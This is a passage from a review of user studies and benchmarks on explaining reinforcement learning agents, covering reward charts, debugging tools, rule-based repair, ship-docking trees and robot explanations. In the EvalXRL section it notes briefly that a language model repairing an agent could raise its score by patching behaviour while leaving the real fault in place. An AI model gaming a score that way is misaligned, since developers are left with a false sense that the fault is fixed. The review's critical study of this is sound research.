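Reward charts have also helped people judge an agent's priorities. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After exclusions, 127 people took part in the study on driving on a simulated motorway and 159 in the study on Pac-Man. In each study, two groups watched short videos of the agents and two saw still images with reward charts. For each format, one group saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and the other saw moments chosen at random. Participants then compared pairs of rewards, such as speed and driving in the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent prioritised or that it was indifferent.

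People with charts did significantly better in both studies, even though they saw still images instead of videos. Choosing the moments with HIGHLIGHTS helped only people without charts, and only in Pac-Man. It made no significant difference overall for people with charts, but it may have helped them with agents whose priorities were close together. For a driver that valued speed only somewhat more than changing lanes, accuracy was 55 percent with both methods and 44 percent with charts alone, though the margins of error overlapped.

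Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have suited this task too well. Participants had to judge which reward mattered more to the agent, and the chart had a bar for each reward, so they could answer mostly by reading the chart correctly.

Amitai and colleagues used the same kind of question to test COViz, their method of showing what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. In their first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation of motorway agents. A control group saw only a summary of each agent's behaviour. In the second study, 49 people saw all three kinds of explanation, with no control group. The table shows the fraction of correct answers and the average satisfaction on a seven-point scale.

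| What participants saw | Correct, study 1 | Satisfaction, study 1 | Correct, study 2 | Satisfaction, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.31 | 5.4 | – | – |
| COViz | 0.42 | 4.9 | 0.40 | 5.16 |
| Reward charts | 0.45 | 5.06 | 0.48 | 5.06 |
| COViz and reward charts | 0.64 | 5.29 | 0.63 | 5.04 |

People who saw the combination were roughly twice as accurate as the control group, the largest benefit in any of these studies. But the combination's charts showed the expected rewards for both the chosen action and the alternative, while the group with charts alone saw only those for the chosen action, so the extra bars, rather than the videos, could explain some of the improvement. In the second study, people also always saw the combination last, when they had had the most practice.

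The scores for the separate methods are harder to interpret. Amitai and colleagues call them better than random, which would be true if participants had three possible answers, including that the agent had no preference, as in Septon and colleagues' studies. Guessing would then score 0.33. If participants had only two possible answers, guessing would score 0.5, and both methods would have done worse than that.

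People's preferences again did not match their accuracy. In the second study, 57 percent of people ranked COViz first, although it produced the lowest accuracy, and 53 percent ranked the combination last. One of them called it "too confusing". In the first study, the control group was the least accurate but had the highest average satisfaction, though the differences in satisfaction were small enough to be due to chance.

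Questions about priorities pose another problem for a developer with a faulty agent, because correct answers may be marked wrong. In the motorway studies, the researchers based the right answers on the rewards they had set, assuming that the agents had learned to follow them. At the fork, a person who read the chart correctly would say that the agent prefers the small treasure. But the large one is worth ten times as much in the reward function, so under this scoring she would be marked wrong for noticing the fault. For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues avoided this by studying the agents' Q-values and actions before deciding what each one preferred.

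### How far do these results apply to developers?

Almost all of these participants were lay people, and most did the tasks online for a few dollars or pounds. Experience with AI did not seem to help in the goal-identification study, where the 39 people who had studied or built AI systems scored 33 percent and the other 61 scored 36 percent. But having taken a course in AI is very different from having built the agent in question. A developer knows the agent's reward function and can spend an afternoon on an explanation, while these participants typically spent 15 to 30 seconds on each question. Developers might therefore succeed with saliency maps where these participants failed. They might also learn nothing new from the reward charts that helped these participants, since developers choose the rewards themselves.

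The tasks were also games or simple simulations. Towers points out that people may treat a video game playfully but examine an agent's decisions more carefully when safety is at stake. People also already have ideas about how to play familiar games, which may be why so many assumed that Pac-Man was trying to survive.

A missing control group is a more serious weakness, because we can't tell how much people would have understood without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group with no explanation. In the goal-identification study, the next-action sentence served as the baseline, and Amitai and colleagues' second study had no baseline. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that people predicted the behaviour of a simulated search-and-rescue team better with a new kind of explanation than with an earlier one,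 but people given no explanation might have done as well as those given the earlier one.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from Anderson and colleagues' experiment and Amitai and colleagues' first study, which both had control groups. In both, people who saw reward charts together with something else better understood what the agent valued. None of these studies provides good evidence that saliency maps alone help people predict an agent's behaviour.

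## Do explanations help developers find and repair faults?

A developer needs to notice when something is wrong with her agent, work out the cause and fix it. She seldom needs to predict the agent's next action, because she can run it and see. A few studies have tested whether explanations help with debugging, mostly with small groups and faults that the researchers had planted.

### Noticing that something is wrong

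After interviewing practitioners, Wu and colleagues tested LangXRL with seven people who build reinforcement learning agents (four engineers, two graduate students and a professor) and seven end users. LangXRL hides one object at a time from the agent and measures how much the agent's action probabilities change. It traces the strongest influences across several time steps and describes them in a sentence, for example that the car saw a pedestrian moving to the right and braked to avoid him. Users can also edit what the agent observed and see whether its decision changes.

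The researchers overrode the agents' decisions at ten moments in a driving simulation and ten in StarCraft II, and asked the developers to report abnormal behaviour. In the driving task, the seven developers caught 61 of the 70 planted errors (87.1 percent) with LangXRL, and 66.2 percent with an older explanation system. The paper summarises this as 20.9 percent more problems, but the difference is 20.9 percentage points. With LangXRL, the developers also reported 33 decisions that nobody had overridden, and other practitioners judged 27 of them abnormal. Those 27 reports may be the best sign that LangXRL is useful, because the researchers had not planted the errors.

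The comparison has several weaknesses. The older system imitated human explanations, and 11 of the 14 participants noticed it contradicting what the agent did. It also presented its explanations as plain text, without LangXRL's interactive display. Nobody looked for errors without any explanation, so the developers might have caught just as many by watching replays. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. No whole number of errors out of 70 gives 66.2 percent. When the participants drove one of the cars themselves, they reached their destination in 90.3 percent of episodes after using LangXRL and 68.4 percent after using the older system, but the abstract gives the improvement as 25.1 percent.

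An overridden decision is also an unusually easy fault to catch with an explanation. LangXRL describes what influenced the network, but the researchers chose the action, so the explanation and the action can contradict each other. One participant said that if the system highlighted a unit's low health and the unit attacked anyway, something had to be wrong. The agent with the discount factor of 0.3 would produce no such contradiction, because it would see the small treasure and collect it, and the explanation would fit that action.

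Olson and colleagues tested whether explanations help people identify a fault inside an agent. They trained a *Space Invaders* agent that could not see its own ship, and showed 60 non-experts one video of it and one of a normal agent. Participants said which agent was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and answered again. Half of the participants saw generated screens on which the agent would have acted differently, and the other half saw the closest matches from recorded play.

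| Share of participants (30 per group) | Generated screens: before | Generated screens: after | Recorded screens: before | Recorded screens: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Also named the flaw | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

No group simply watched the videos a second time, but the group with recorded screens had the same practice and didn't improve at picking the flawed agent, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the other group's gain. Some of the gain may have come from a chart that participants saw before answering again. It showed how often they had said that each agent was paying attention to the ship, the aliens and so on, and some said it had influenced them most. A developer looking at the same screens wouldn't have this chart and would have to keep count herself.

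The generated screens were more useful than the recorded ones, although they had blurred areas and were sometimes missing a bullet. The recorded screens were real but often a poor match, and in one example the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. All 60 participants said they found their explanations useful, including those who did no better with them.

### Naming the cause

Someone who guessed on both of Olson and colleagues' questions would get both right 12.5 percent of the time, so 17 percent is barely better than chance and 60 percent is much better. But those participants had the help of a normal agent for comparison and a list of four possible faults.

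Singh and colleagues tested their world-model explanations on faults in an agent's surroundings. They trained agents to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a small game world that never changed during training. Then they moved, blocked or removed an object, so that the agent failed or wasted time. Seventy non-experts watched videos of four such cases and looked at four snapshots from each. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of the scene the agent would have needed to act correctly. All 70 then answered by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a one in 16 chance of being right.

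People who saw the generated pictures gave correct answers 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent for people who didn't. The pictures helped in all four cases. In the hardest, which involved the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need, 27 percent of answers were correct with the pictures and 3 percent without. Both groups took about three and a half minutes per case, and the group with pictures reported a lower mental workload. This is one of the few studies to measure the time and effort that readers spend on an explanation.

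The control group had no explanation, which makes this a fairer test than Wu and colleagues'. But the pictures nearly showed participants the answer. The model that drew them was trained only on the original kitchen, so a participant could often find the missing object by comparing two images. A developer normally has the original environment and could make that comparison without the model. The researchers also made sure that one of the four snapshots showed the moment when the agent went wrong, and finding that moment can be a large part of debugging.

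Amitai and colleagues made participants do more of the searching when they tested their query tool, ASQ-IT. In an earlier test, 38 lay people matched queries to clips and descriptions, and about 90 percent answered correctly on four of the six questions. For the debugging test, they built a simulated car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen. From then on, it tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI had to find this trigger. Eight could request clips with ASQ-IT, and five could page through 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. They all practised on a different faulty car, then watched two clips of the test car, proposed possible triggers and used their tool to check them.

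| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | Video summaries (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct trigger among first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Revised their guesses while checking | 6 | 1 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The people with fixed summaries made better first guesses. They based them on examples they had seen while practising, whereas three of the eight ASQ-IT users suggested causes that had never come up, such as speed. But three of the five people with summaries then dropped the correct trigger for a vaguer one. They couldn't retrieve the clips that would have tested it, and one said that even 100 more videos wouldn't help because they needed to refute a hypothesis.

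With so few people, both results could be luck. If the tools made no difference, the summaries would lead by this much on first guesses about 9 percent of the time, and ASQ-IT would lead by this much on final answers about 32 percent of the time. The test also suited ASQ-IT, because the trigger was a combination of two items on its menus. If the trigger had been the car's speed, which was not on the menus, no query could have isolated it. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a developer could get ideas from a summary and then test them with queries.

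### Looking without a list of suspects

In all but one of these studies, the participants knew a fault existed and usually had a good idea of what kind it was. Developers often lack this knowledge. The exception concerns house prices, not agents. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) planted two faults in a set of Californian housing data. He changed the income figures for a quarter of the areas with expensive houses, and swapped the labels for longitude and number of households. He then asked 21 people to use SHAP and LIME to check whether a model trained on the data was working as intended. Fourteen were computer science students, and the rest were professional developers, data scientists and researchers.

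Two people found a fault using SHAP and one found a fault using LIME. Yet participants were positive about both tools, and said they understood the model and had confidence in it. The explanations contained a clue, because they showed that after the swap latitude mattered a great deal to the predicted price and "longitude" hardly mattered, which makes little sense for a location. Most people either did not notice this or did not find it suspicious.

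Weber's study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether SHAP and LIME helped participants, had no effect or distracted them from the data. He also points out that neither tool was designed for debugging and that many participants were inexperienced. In a separate survey of 17 people, about half of the experienced respondents saw some benefit for finding faults, while none of the inexperienced ones were convinced. He suspects that experienced users mainly use such tools to confirm ideas they already have.

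That would explain why the results get worse with fewer hints. A list containing the word "ship" gives people something to suspect, so the explanation only has to confirm it, but the developer at the fork has no list containing "discount factor". An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same explanations of the same faulty agent, and only one group a list of possible causes.

### From an explanation to a repair

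Two of the practitioners Wu and colleagues interviewed said explanations had led them to a fix, but few cases with numbers have been published.

Sullivan and Longo (2023), in *Optimizing Deep Q-Learning Experience Replay with SHAP Explanations*, tried to reduce the memory a DQN needs. A DQN stores its past experiences and repeatedly learns from random samples of them. Many developers make this store large enough for a million experiences without testing whether a smaller one would do. Sullivan and Longo trained agents in 23 simulations, reducing the store in stages to as few as 500 experiences, and compared the rewards. At each stage they also made SHAP charts of what the agent was responding to. They could cut the store by at least half in 18 of the simulations.

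The reduction is useful, but the explanations may have contributed little to it. The reward comparison is enough to show how small the store can be, and Sullivan and Longo report no case in which a SHAP chart changed their decision. Four of the 18 reductions were from a million experiences to 500,000 in Atari games, but each agent trained for only 200 episodes. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, that produces 200,000 experiences, so neither store would fill up and halving the size would make no difference.

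Another approach lets the user repair the agent by editing its explanation. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) tested this with 13 people who were not experts in reinforcement learning and a bot that played a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* The user pauses the game and asks, for example, why the bot didn't jump. The answer lists the features that mattered, the bot's immediate goal and what would have happened otherwise. The user then uses menus to change the features, action and goal. The system trains the bot briefly in a small area where the chosen goal is the only reward, and applies the result to every situation that matches the description. An explanation takes about 5 to 15 seconds and a repair about 5 to 30 seconds.

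Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that users could diagnose and repair the bot's behaviour and adapt its style of play to their taste. The speed depends on a simple description of the game, with a three-by-three grid of terrain and a few other features, so it might not carry over to an agent that takes raw images as input. This kind of repair can also leave the cause of a fault in place. At the fork, a user could set the large treasure as the goal and send the agent down the long corridor every time, but the discount factor would still be 0.3, and the agent would make the same mistake wherever another reward was delayed.

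### Repairing an agent with its own rules

The most substantial repairs come from LEGIBLE, a method that Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, tested on *Pac-Man* and simulated driving. It works as follows:

1. Record 600 episodes of the trained agent, and use LIME to estimate which features matter most to each action.
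2. Search for short rules that match the agent's behaviour, favouring the important features. One such rule is that the agent avoids going north when there is a wall to the north.
3. Extend each rule using symmetries that a person has written down. Turning the maze by 90 degrees shouldn't change what counts as a sensible move, so the rule about north also gives rules about east, south and west.
4. Force the agent to obey each extended set of rules and measure its score. If the score rises significantly, the agent had not learned to apply the rule everywhere.
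5. Combine the sets that helped, keeping each one only if the score goes up again.

The agent needs no retraining. The table compares average scores in four of the 11 environments with those of agents that trained for twice as long.

| Environment | Original agent | Trained twice as long | Original agent with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast motorway | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |
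| *Pac-Man*, original maze | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |
| Road junction | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The rules beat the extra training in all 11 environments, though the gain was marginal at the road junction. They also describe each weakness in a readable form. In two of the *Pac-Man* mazes, the agent scored higher when it had to obey the rule against walking into walls whichever direction it was moving. In the larger of these mazes, it had learned only narrower versions of the rule for some directions.

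It is less clear how much the explanations contributed. Tappler and colleagues also generated random rules with the same lengths and feature values as the agent's own rules. In *Pac-Man*, random rules seldom raised the score. But on the fast motorway, 20 percent of the random sets raised it significantly, compared with 12 percent of the sets based on the agent's own rules. Random sets also did better in two other driving environments. The largest repair in the table therefore comes from an environment where random rules exposed weaknesses more often than the agent's own rules did. Tappler and colleagues didn't build a full repair from random rules, which would have shown whether the agent's own rules were needed.

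LEGIBLE could repair the agent at the fork if the developer wrote down the right relation. The agent has learned to take the large treasure when it is two steps away. If the developer states that a few extra steps should make no difference, LEGIBLE extends the rule to three, four and five steps, and the agent's reward rises from 1 to 10. This would also point her to distance as the problem. A mirror symmetry would reveal nothing, because the agent takes the small treasure whether it is on the left or the right. *Gimitest* (2026) describes a general tool for testing policies that includes checks based on such relations, and warns that a program can pass them all and still be wrong.

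### Scoring methods by the repairs they lead to

No study described so far measures how well the same developer repairs an agent with each of several explanation methods. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (August 2026) propose such a comparison, with a language model in place of the developer. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, gives the model a deliberately broken agent and lets it read and edit code, run experiments and retrain the agent. In some runs the model also gets an explanation method, with its documentation and tools, and can use it as often as its budget allows. The paper presents the design and leaves the first trial for a later paper.

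The score measures how much of the lost performance the model recovers:

repair score = (repaired − broken) / (sound − broken)

Suppose the broken agent scores 20 on its task, a sound one scores 100, and one that the model repaired with an explanation method scores 80. The repair score is (80 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 0.75. If the model reaches 0.60 without the method, the method has added 0.15. Most of the human studies lack this comparison with unaided performance. In another set of runs, the model gets a plain description of the fault. If it still can't fully repair the agent, the difficulty is in engineering the repair rather than diagnosing the fault.

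One of the planned faults, the discount factor of 0.3 on a six-by-six grid with treasures worth 10 and 1, may be a poor test because the language model can read the value in the training code. If the model repairs the agent almost perfectly without an explanation, no explanation method can add much, and all of them will look useless. Some of the other faults are not visible in the code. For example, an agent that controls the cooling of a data centre is trained in summer weather and then has to work in winter. An explanation is more likely to help with faults like this.

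### Can an explanation make things worse?

Rachum and colleagues predict that for at least one fault, some method will lead to worse repairs than no method. They expect this when a method draws attention to something true that isn't the cause of the fault. At the fork, a saliency map that correctly highlights the small treasure could lead a developer to redesign the agent's vision. They cite AuditBench, a 2026 test of tools for investigating language models, in which tools that scored well by themselves often failed to help an automated investigator. In the human studies, the closest result to harm is the fall from 63 to 47 percent in Olson and colleagues' second group, which could be due to chance.

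The benchmark's design calls for at least six runs for each pairing of a fault with a method, which may be too few to detect harm. Nine faults and four methods make 36 pairings, and the more pairings the researchers test, the stronger the evidence they need for each one. Under one of the two statistical tests they suggest, six runs can't give a p-value below 0.016. With their correction for multiple tests, they could then confirm harm only if at least 12 of the 36 pairings showed it in every run. With ten runs, a single harmful pairing could be enough. They plan to set the number of runs after a pilot, so they can still increase it.

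They will also report scores below zero, to show when a repair makes the agent worse. For example, if a repair lowered the agent's score from 20 to 12, the formula would give −0.1, but the main score would be set to 0, the same as for a repair that did nothing.

Rachum and colleagues point out that their planted faults don't reproduce some real ones, such as errors in data processing and mismatches between software versions, so a good score shows only that a method helps with faults like theirs. They also caution that a language model may identify a common fault from its training data, without help from an explanation, and that the score depends partly on how well a method's documentation is written.

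Their main doubt is whether a language model can stand in for a person. They propose to compare its verdicts with those of about 12 people who have programming experience. Until then, they propose to use the benchmark as a filter, arguing that a method that doesn't help the model is unlikely to help a person. This seems too strong for methods that rely on human eyesight. Olson and colleagues' pictures helped people see that a ship never moved, but a language model that reads images poorly might learn nothing from them.

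### Who pays for reading the explanations?

If language models do the debugging, developers pay for computing instead of spending time reading the explanations. The explanations also needn't be easy for a person to follow, so a long table of Shapley values might work better than a heat map. Rachum and colleagues expect tests with language models to cost orders of magnitude less than tests with people, and some of that saving should also apply to ordinary debugging.

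Automation also reduces the work involved in the alternatives, so it doesn't necessarily make explanations more worthwhile. A language model can write the behavioural test at the fork, read the reward log and try a new discount factor without an explanation. Under the break-even rule, explanations gain only if the work they require falls faster than the work they replace. Retraining will still use a lot of computing time, so explanations are most likely to be worthwhile where each retraining run is long.

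The developer also still has to check the repair. A model can get a high repair score without identifying the cause of the fault, and Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method could raise the score without improving anyone's understanding. For example, a model might add a rule that sends the agent to the large treasure but leave the discount factor at 0.3. If the developer doesn't read the change, she may copy that discount factor into her next agent.

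## What changes when the agent controls a robot?

A developer who suspects that her treasure agent's discount factor is wrong can move the treasure, retrain the agent and try again, losing at most an afternoon. When the agent controls a robot, a mistake can damage the machine or hurt someone, and she can't replay the same moment as often as she likes. These differences make explanations more attractive for robots than for games, but they also make several of the techniques harder to use.

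In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) set out to explain an agent's commands while it steers a simulated ship. The agent is a network trained by reinforcement learning to bring the ship from up to 400 metres away to a berth in a model of Trondheim harbour.

At every step, the network controlling the ship sets five values: the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them. A developer can ask why a game agent pressed one of its few buttons instead of another. That question is harder to apply to the ship because forces and angles vary continuously, and it isn't useful to know why a force was 40 kilonewtons instead of 41. The commands also depend on each other, since a thruster's angle makes no difference when its force is zero.

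Training the docking agent took about 6 million steps, or at least 2,400 attempts. If each attempt took ten minutes on a real ship, training would take at least 400 hours, and the ship would crash many times early on. Developers therefore train such agents in simulators, which omit some real conditions. This simulator includes no external forces, although wind and waves disturb a real ship most when it moves slowly near a quay.

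A real robot can also fail when its policy is sound. If a sensor gives the wrong distance to the quay, or a thruster delivers half the force it should, the ship may crash even though the network does what it learned to do. A developer who relied on a correct explanation of the network would then look for the fault in the wrong part of the system. She would need to compare the sensor readings with the ship's true position, and the network's commands with the ship's movement.

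Even the discount factor is harder to judge. The ship's agent used 0.99, which would be fine at the fork. But docking takes about 750 steps, and 0.99⁷⁵⁰ is about 0.0005, so a reward given only at the berth would have almost no value at the start. The agent probably learned anyway because it also received rewards for getting closer to the berth.

### A simple formula for each region

The network has about 166,000 weights. To explain it, Gjærum and colleagues built a linear model tree, which works as follows:

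1. Run the network from many starting points and record each situation with the five commands it gives.
2. Divide the situations into regions with yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ship is more than 50 metres from the berth. Choose each test to reduce the error in the next step.
3. In each region, fit one linear formula per command to the network's outputs.
4. Run the tree alongside the network. The network steers, and the tree supplies the explanations.

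In each region, the formula for a command and the contribution of feature i are:

command = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c

contribution of feature i = wᵢxᵢ / (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + …)

Here the x's are the features, such as distance and speed, the w's are the fitted weights, and c is a constant. Suppose a thruster's force in one region is 0.5 × distance − 20 × speed + 4. At a distance of 20 metres and a speed of 0.3 metres per second, the distance term is 10 and the speed term is −6, so the force is 8. Distance contributes 10/(10 + 6), or 63 percent, and speed contributes −38 percent.

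These contributions can mislead. A feature whose value is zero always gets a contribution of zero, even if a small change in it would greatly alter the command. For example, when a ship points in exactly the right direction, its heading gets a contribution of zero. The calculation also ignores the tests that led to the region. If the region's formula is only a constant, the method gives no explanation.

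Ignoring the tree's tests would be a serious problem at the fork, where a single test on distance can express the whole policy. If a wheeled robot's tree had a constant steering angle on each side of that test, the display of contributions would be blank.

### How closely does the tree follow the network?

The first tree was slow to build because each round added data from the runs in which the previous tree had failed. In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) later made the tree test position and heading first, then the nearest obstacle, then speed. This removed the need for repeated rounds and cut the time to build a 50-region tree from 171 to 118 seconds. The errors below are averaged over the five commands and given as percentages of each command's range.

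| Tree | Regions | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | 681 | 7.6–9.3% |
| Second paper, tests in any order | 467 | 3.8–7.8% |
| Second paper, tests in a set order | 100 | 1.8–2.7% |
| Second paper, tests in a set order | 312 | 1.3–2.2% |

Even if errors average only 2 percent, they can build up over hundreds of steps. When the first tree steered the ship itself, it crashed about 3 percent more often than the network. On one difficult route close to the harbour's edge, the kind of situation where an operator most needs the explanation to be right, the network docked successfully but all three later trees failed.

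The first tree differed most from the network in runs where the network failed. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a large difference could trigger an alarm. An alarm might be more useful to operators than the contributions, because they wouldn't have to interpret anything. Gjærum and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms it would raise.

None of these trees is easy to read as a whole. Gjærum and colleagues accept this and choose among them by accuracy alone, so a developer gets an explanation of each command but no overview of the policy.

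### Fast enough to use live

The tree's main advantage is speed. In the version with 312 regions, finding the right region takes at most 12 tests, and the five formulas need about 40 multiplications. The network needs about 166,000 multiplications to choose its commands, so explaining those commands adds very little computation.

SHAP and LIME take longer because they run the network on many altered inputs for every explanation. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas, 2021) compares both with a tree on the same ship. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) cites that comparison as evidence that fitting a new model for each explanation is often too slow for live use.

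The gap may be smaller for this ship than for a robot with a camera. The tree uses only eight features, so an exact Shapley calculation covers 256 combinations. At 100 network runs per combination, the total is 25,600 runs, which a modern processor could probably finish in well under a second if it ran them together. A camera image has thousands of pixels, so an exact calculation over them would be impossible.

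The same tree can also produce counterfactual explanations. The search starts in the region containing the ship's present situation and moves outwards to neighbouring regions. In each one, it looks for a situation close to the present one that would lead to clearly different commands, preferably with only a few features changed. (The paper's formula has a minus sign that would reward changing more features, presumably a misprint.) The method then feeds the new situation to the network and reports the commands the network gives. The reported commands are therefore always the network's own, even if the tree is inaccurate, but a closer counterfactual might exist.

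On a laptop, this took an average of 0.036 seconds for the ship and 0.21 seconds for a simpler task, balancing a pendulum. Both are fast enough for a person watching a screen. But these are averages over 250 situations, and a system that had to warn an operator before a collision would need a limit on how long the slowest case could take.

Some of the counterfactuals were physically impossible. The pendulum's observations include the horizontal and vertical position of its free end, which always lies on a circle. If an explanation changes only one coordinate, it almost always describes a pendulum of the wrong length. Gjærum and colleagues fixed this by describing the position as an angle. The ship's counterfactuals are harder to fix because the harbour walls are fixed, so the ship's position and heading determine its distance to the nearest wall. A counterfactual such as "if the wall had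 been five metres further away" describes a different harbour unless the ship moves too.

Small errors from sensor noise could also make the displayed explanation jump back and forth while the ship hardly moves, because the tree's formulas change abruptly at the border between two regions. The simulated tests did not cover this.

### Different screens for developers and sailors

The second docking paper proposes two displays. Developers, who can study the data for as long as they like, get graphs of every feature, command and contribution over a whole run, with shading where the tree and network disagree. A sailor who may have to take over gets a picture of the ship with its thrusters, and the contributions combined into four groups: distance to the berth, speed, obstacles and heading.

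This is a sensible division, but combining the contributions removes their signs. A long bar for speed shows the sailor that speed affected the commands, but not whether the ship is going too fast. Gjærum and colleagues warn that people might confuse the two. They tested neither display on its intended users, so the docking research shows that explanations can be fast and fairly accurate, but not that they help those users.

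### Helping a robot that has failed

When a robot stops, the person next to it needs to know what to do. In 2021, Das, Banerjee and Chernova published work on generating explanations that help people assist a robot better after a fault. A related method by Das and Chernova links a failure to particular objects and their positions. *Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method improved people's understanding of the robot.

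A robot might explain that it can't reach a cup because a box is in front of it, and a person can then move the box. This is useful, but it explains the scene rather than the policy, and the explanation would be the same whether a neural network or a hand-written plan controlled the arm. Its usefulness is therefore weak evidence about explanations of learned policies. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera's *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) reviews how robots can explain themselves, and much of the work it covers concerns explicit plans. Of the nine approaches in its main table, only the docking tree is for explaining black-box models.

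De Heuvel and colleagues describe an earlier study with a virtual robot, by Hald and others, which found that explanations could help people adjust their trust after a mistake, but that explanations alone could not repair it. In another study, by Edmonds and others, live displays of a robot's internal decisions increased trust more than written summaries did, even when the displayed part of the system was not the one that made the robot perform best. Measuring trust is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people give the robot the right help.

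### Glowing furniture

De Heuvel and colleagues tested explanations of a policy that a simulated robot had learned through reinforcement learning. The robot drove around furniture, using a laser scanner to measure distances. Twenty-four people watched it in virtual reality. In some scenes, objects had glowing outlines, which were thicker for objects that had more influence on the robot's forward speed. In others, people saw the laser beams, both displays, or neither. After three seconds the robot stopped, and people ranked five objects by their importance to the robot.

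People ranked the objects more accurately when the outlines were visible, with an average correlation with the correct order of 0.52, compared with 0.42 without outlines. Five objects make ten pairs, so, ignoring ties, people put about 7.6 pairs in the right order with outlines and 7.1 without.

This is a small gain for a test that nearly gave people the answer. The correct order came from the same scores that set the outlines' thickness, so the task mainly measured how well people could read the display. It did not test whether those scores described the robot correctly, or whether people could predict where the robot would go next. People without outlines did fairly well by assuming that objects close to the robot or in its path mattered most.

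People rated their understanding of the robot's information processing at 5.5 out of 7 with the outlines, compared with 4.6 with neither display. The rating was also 5.5 with the laser beams alone, although the beams showed only what the robot could sense and did not significantly improve the rankings. Neither display significantly changed trust.

The outlines also left out information an operator would want. They covered forward speed but not turning, and did not distinguish objects that slowed the robot from objects that sped it up. The scores were rescaled at each moment so that the highest was always 1. An object could therefore glow brightly even when nothing in the room had much influence.

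### Can a helpful robot get in the way?

*Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people learn a task by doing it. Fifty-five people had 30 minutes to work out how to run a simulated nuclear power plant. Twenty-two could ask a computer what it would do and why, and 22 could ask iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The other 11 had no help. In each assisted group, half got explanations based on the most important features of the situation, and half got explanations that contrasted the advice with what they had been about to do.

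The unassisted group did better on the final test than three of the four assisted groups. Its members had tried more actions and caused more accidents while practising, which probably taught them how the plant worked. When everyone then ran the plant for ten minutes without advice, the unassisted group performed about as well as the others.

The advice came from a decision tree trained with reinforcement learning, so the policy was both learned and readable. But the tree did not control iCub's body, and the robot only talked. The study also had no group that received advice without reasons, so the explanations may not have been to blame. People who asked questions had to wait for spoken answers and could follow the advice without thinking about it.

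After hearing a contrasting reason, people who had planned something else followed the robot's advice 65 percent of the time and the computer's 47 percent. The robot's advice was good, so following it did little immediate harm. If the robot's policy were faulty, a persuasive robot could make an operator less likely to step in.

### What robot developers ask for

In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues questioned 29 people with at least a year's experience of motion planning, which means calculating a path that takes a robot to its goal without collisions. All but three were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or faculty. The study focused on classical planners, which search for a path using rules that people wrote, not on learned policies.

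The experts were keen on explanations for debugging. They wanted pictures of where a path became impossible, and seven of the 29 asked for advice on what to change. They disliked explanations that didn't reach the underlying cause. In one example, the explanation for the planner's poor path was that it ran out of time, and an expert objected that running time "is usually a symptom, not a cause".

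Many of the experts would look for the cause of a planner's failure to find a path by removing a constraint and running the planner again. If it then finds a path, that constraint was part of the problem. This is often quick with a classical planner, whereas a similar experiment on a learned policy usually means retraining it. A few experts worried that explanations would need a lot of computation. The questionnaire recorded what the experts wanted but did not test whether it would help them.

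Robot engineers in industry also depend on seeing the robot move. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) observed four engineers at a small German company on two days eight weeks apart, though one engineer missed the second day. They program industrial robots and check the movements in a simulator. Each worked on six kinds of task, such as reversing a path or finding errors in a program, using a coding agent for half of them. They finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it.

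The coding agent could read the program but could not see the simulated robot. The engineers named this as a problem, and Fares and Herbold think it contributed to the agent's poor results. But the engineers were also new to such agents and used this one even for trivial edits. The company's confidentiality rules did not allow cloud models, so the agent used an open-weight model on a single graphics processor. A stronger model might have done better.

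Neither study tests explanations of learned policies. The experts had classical planners in mind, and the industrial robots followed programs that people wrote. Both studies still suggest that an explanation for robot developers should appear next to the moving robot, because these developers already look for faults there.

### Teaching a robot after watching it

A direct test would give robot developers a faulty learned policy and show explanations to only half of them. It would also include hardware faults, such as a broken sensor, to find out whether explaining the policy distracts developers from them. None of these studies ran such a test. In the closest one, *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024), 26 university staff and students taught a simulated robot to navigate a grid.

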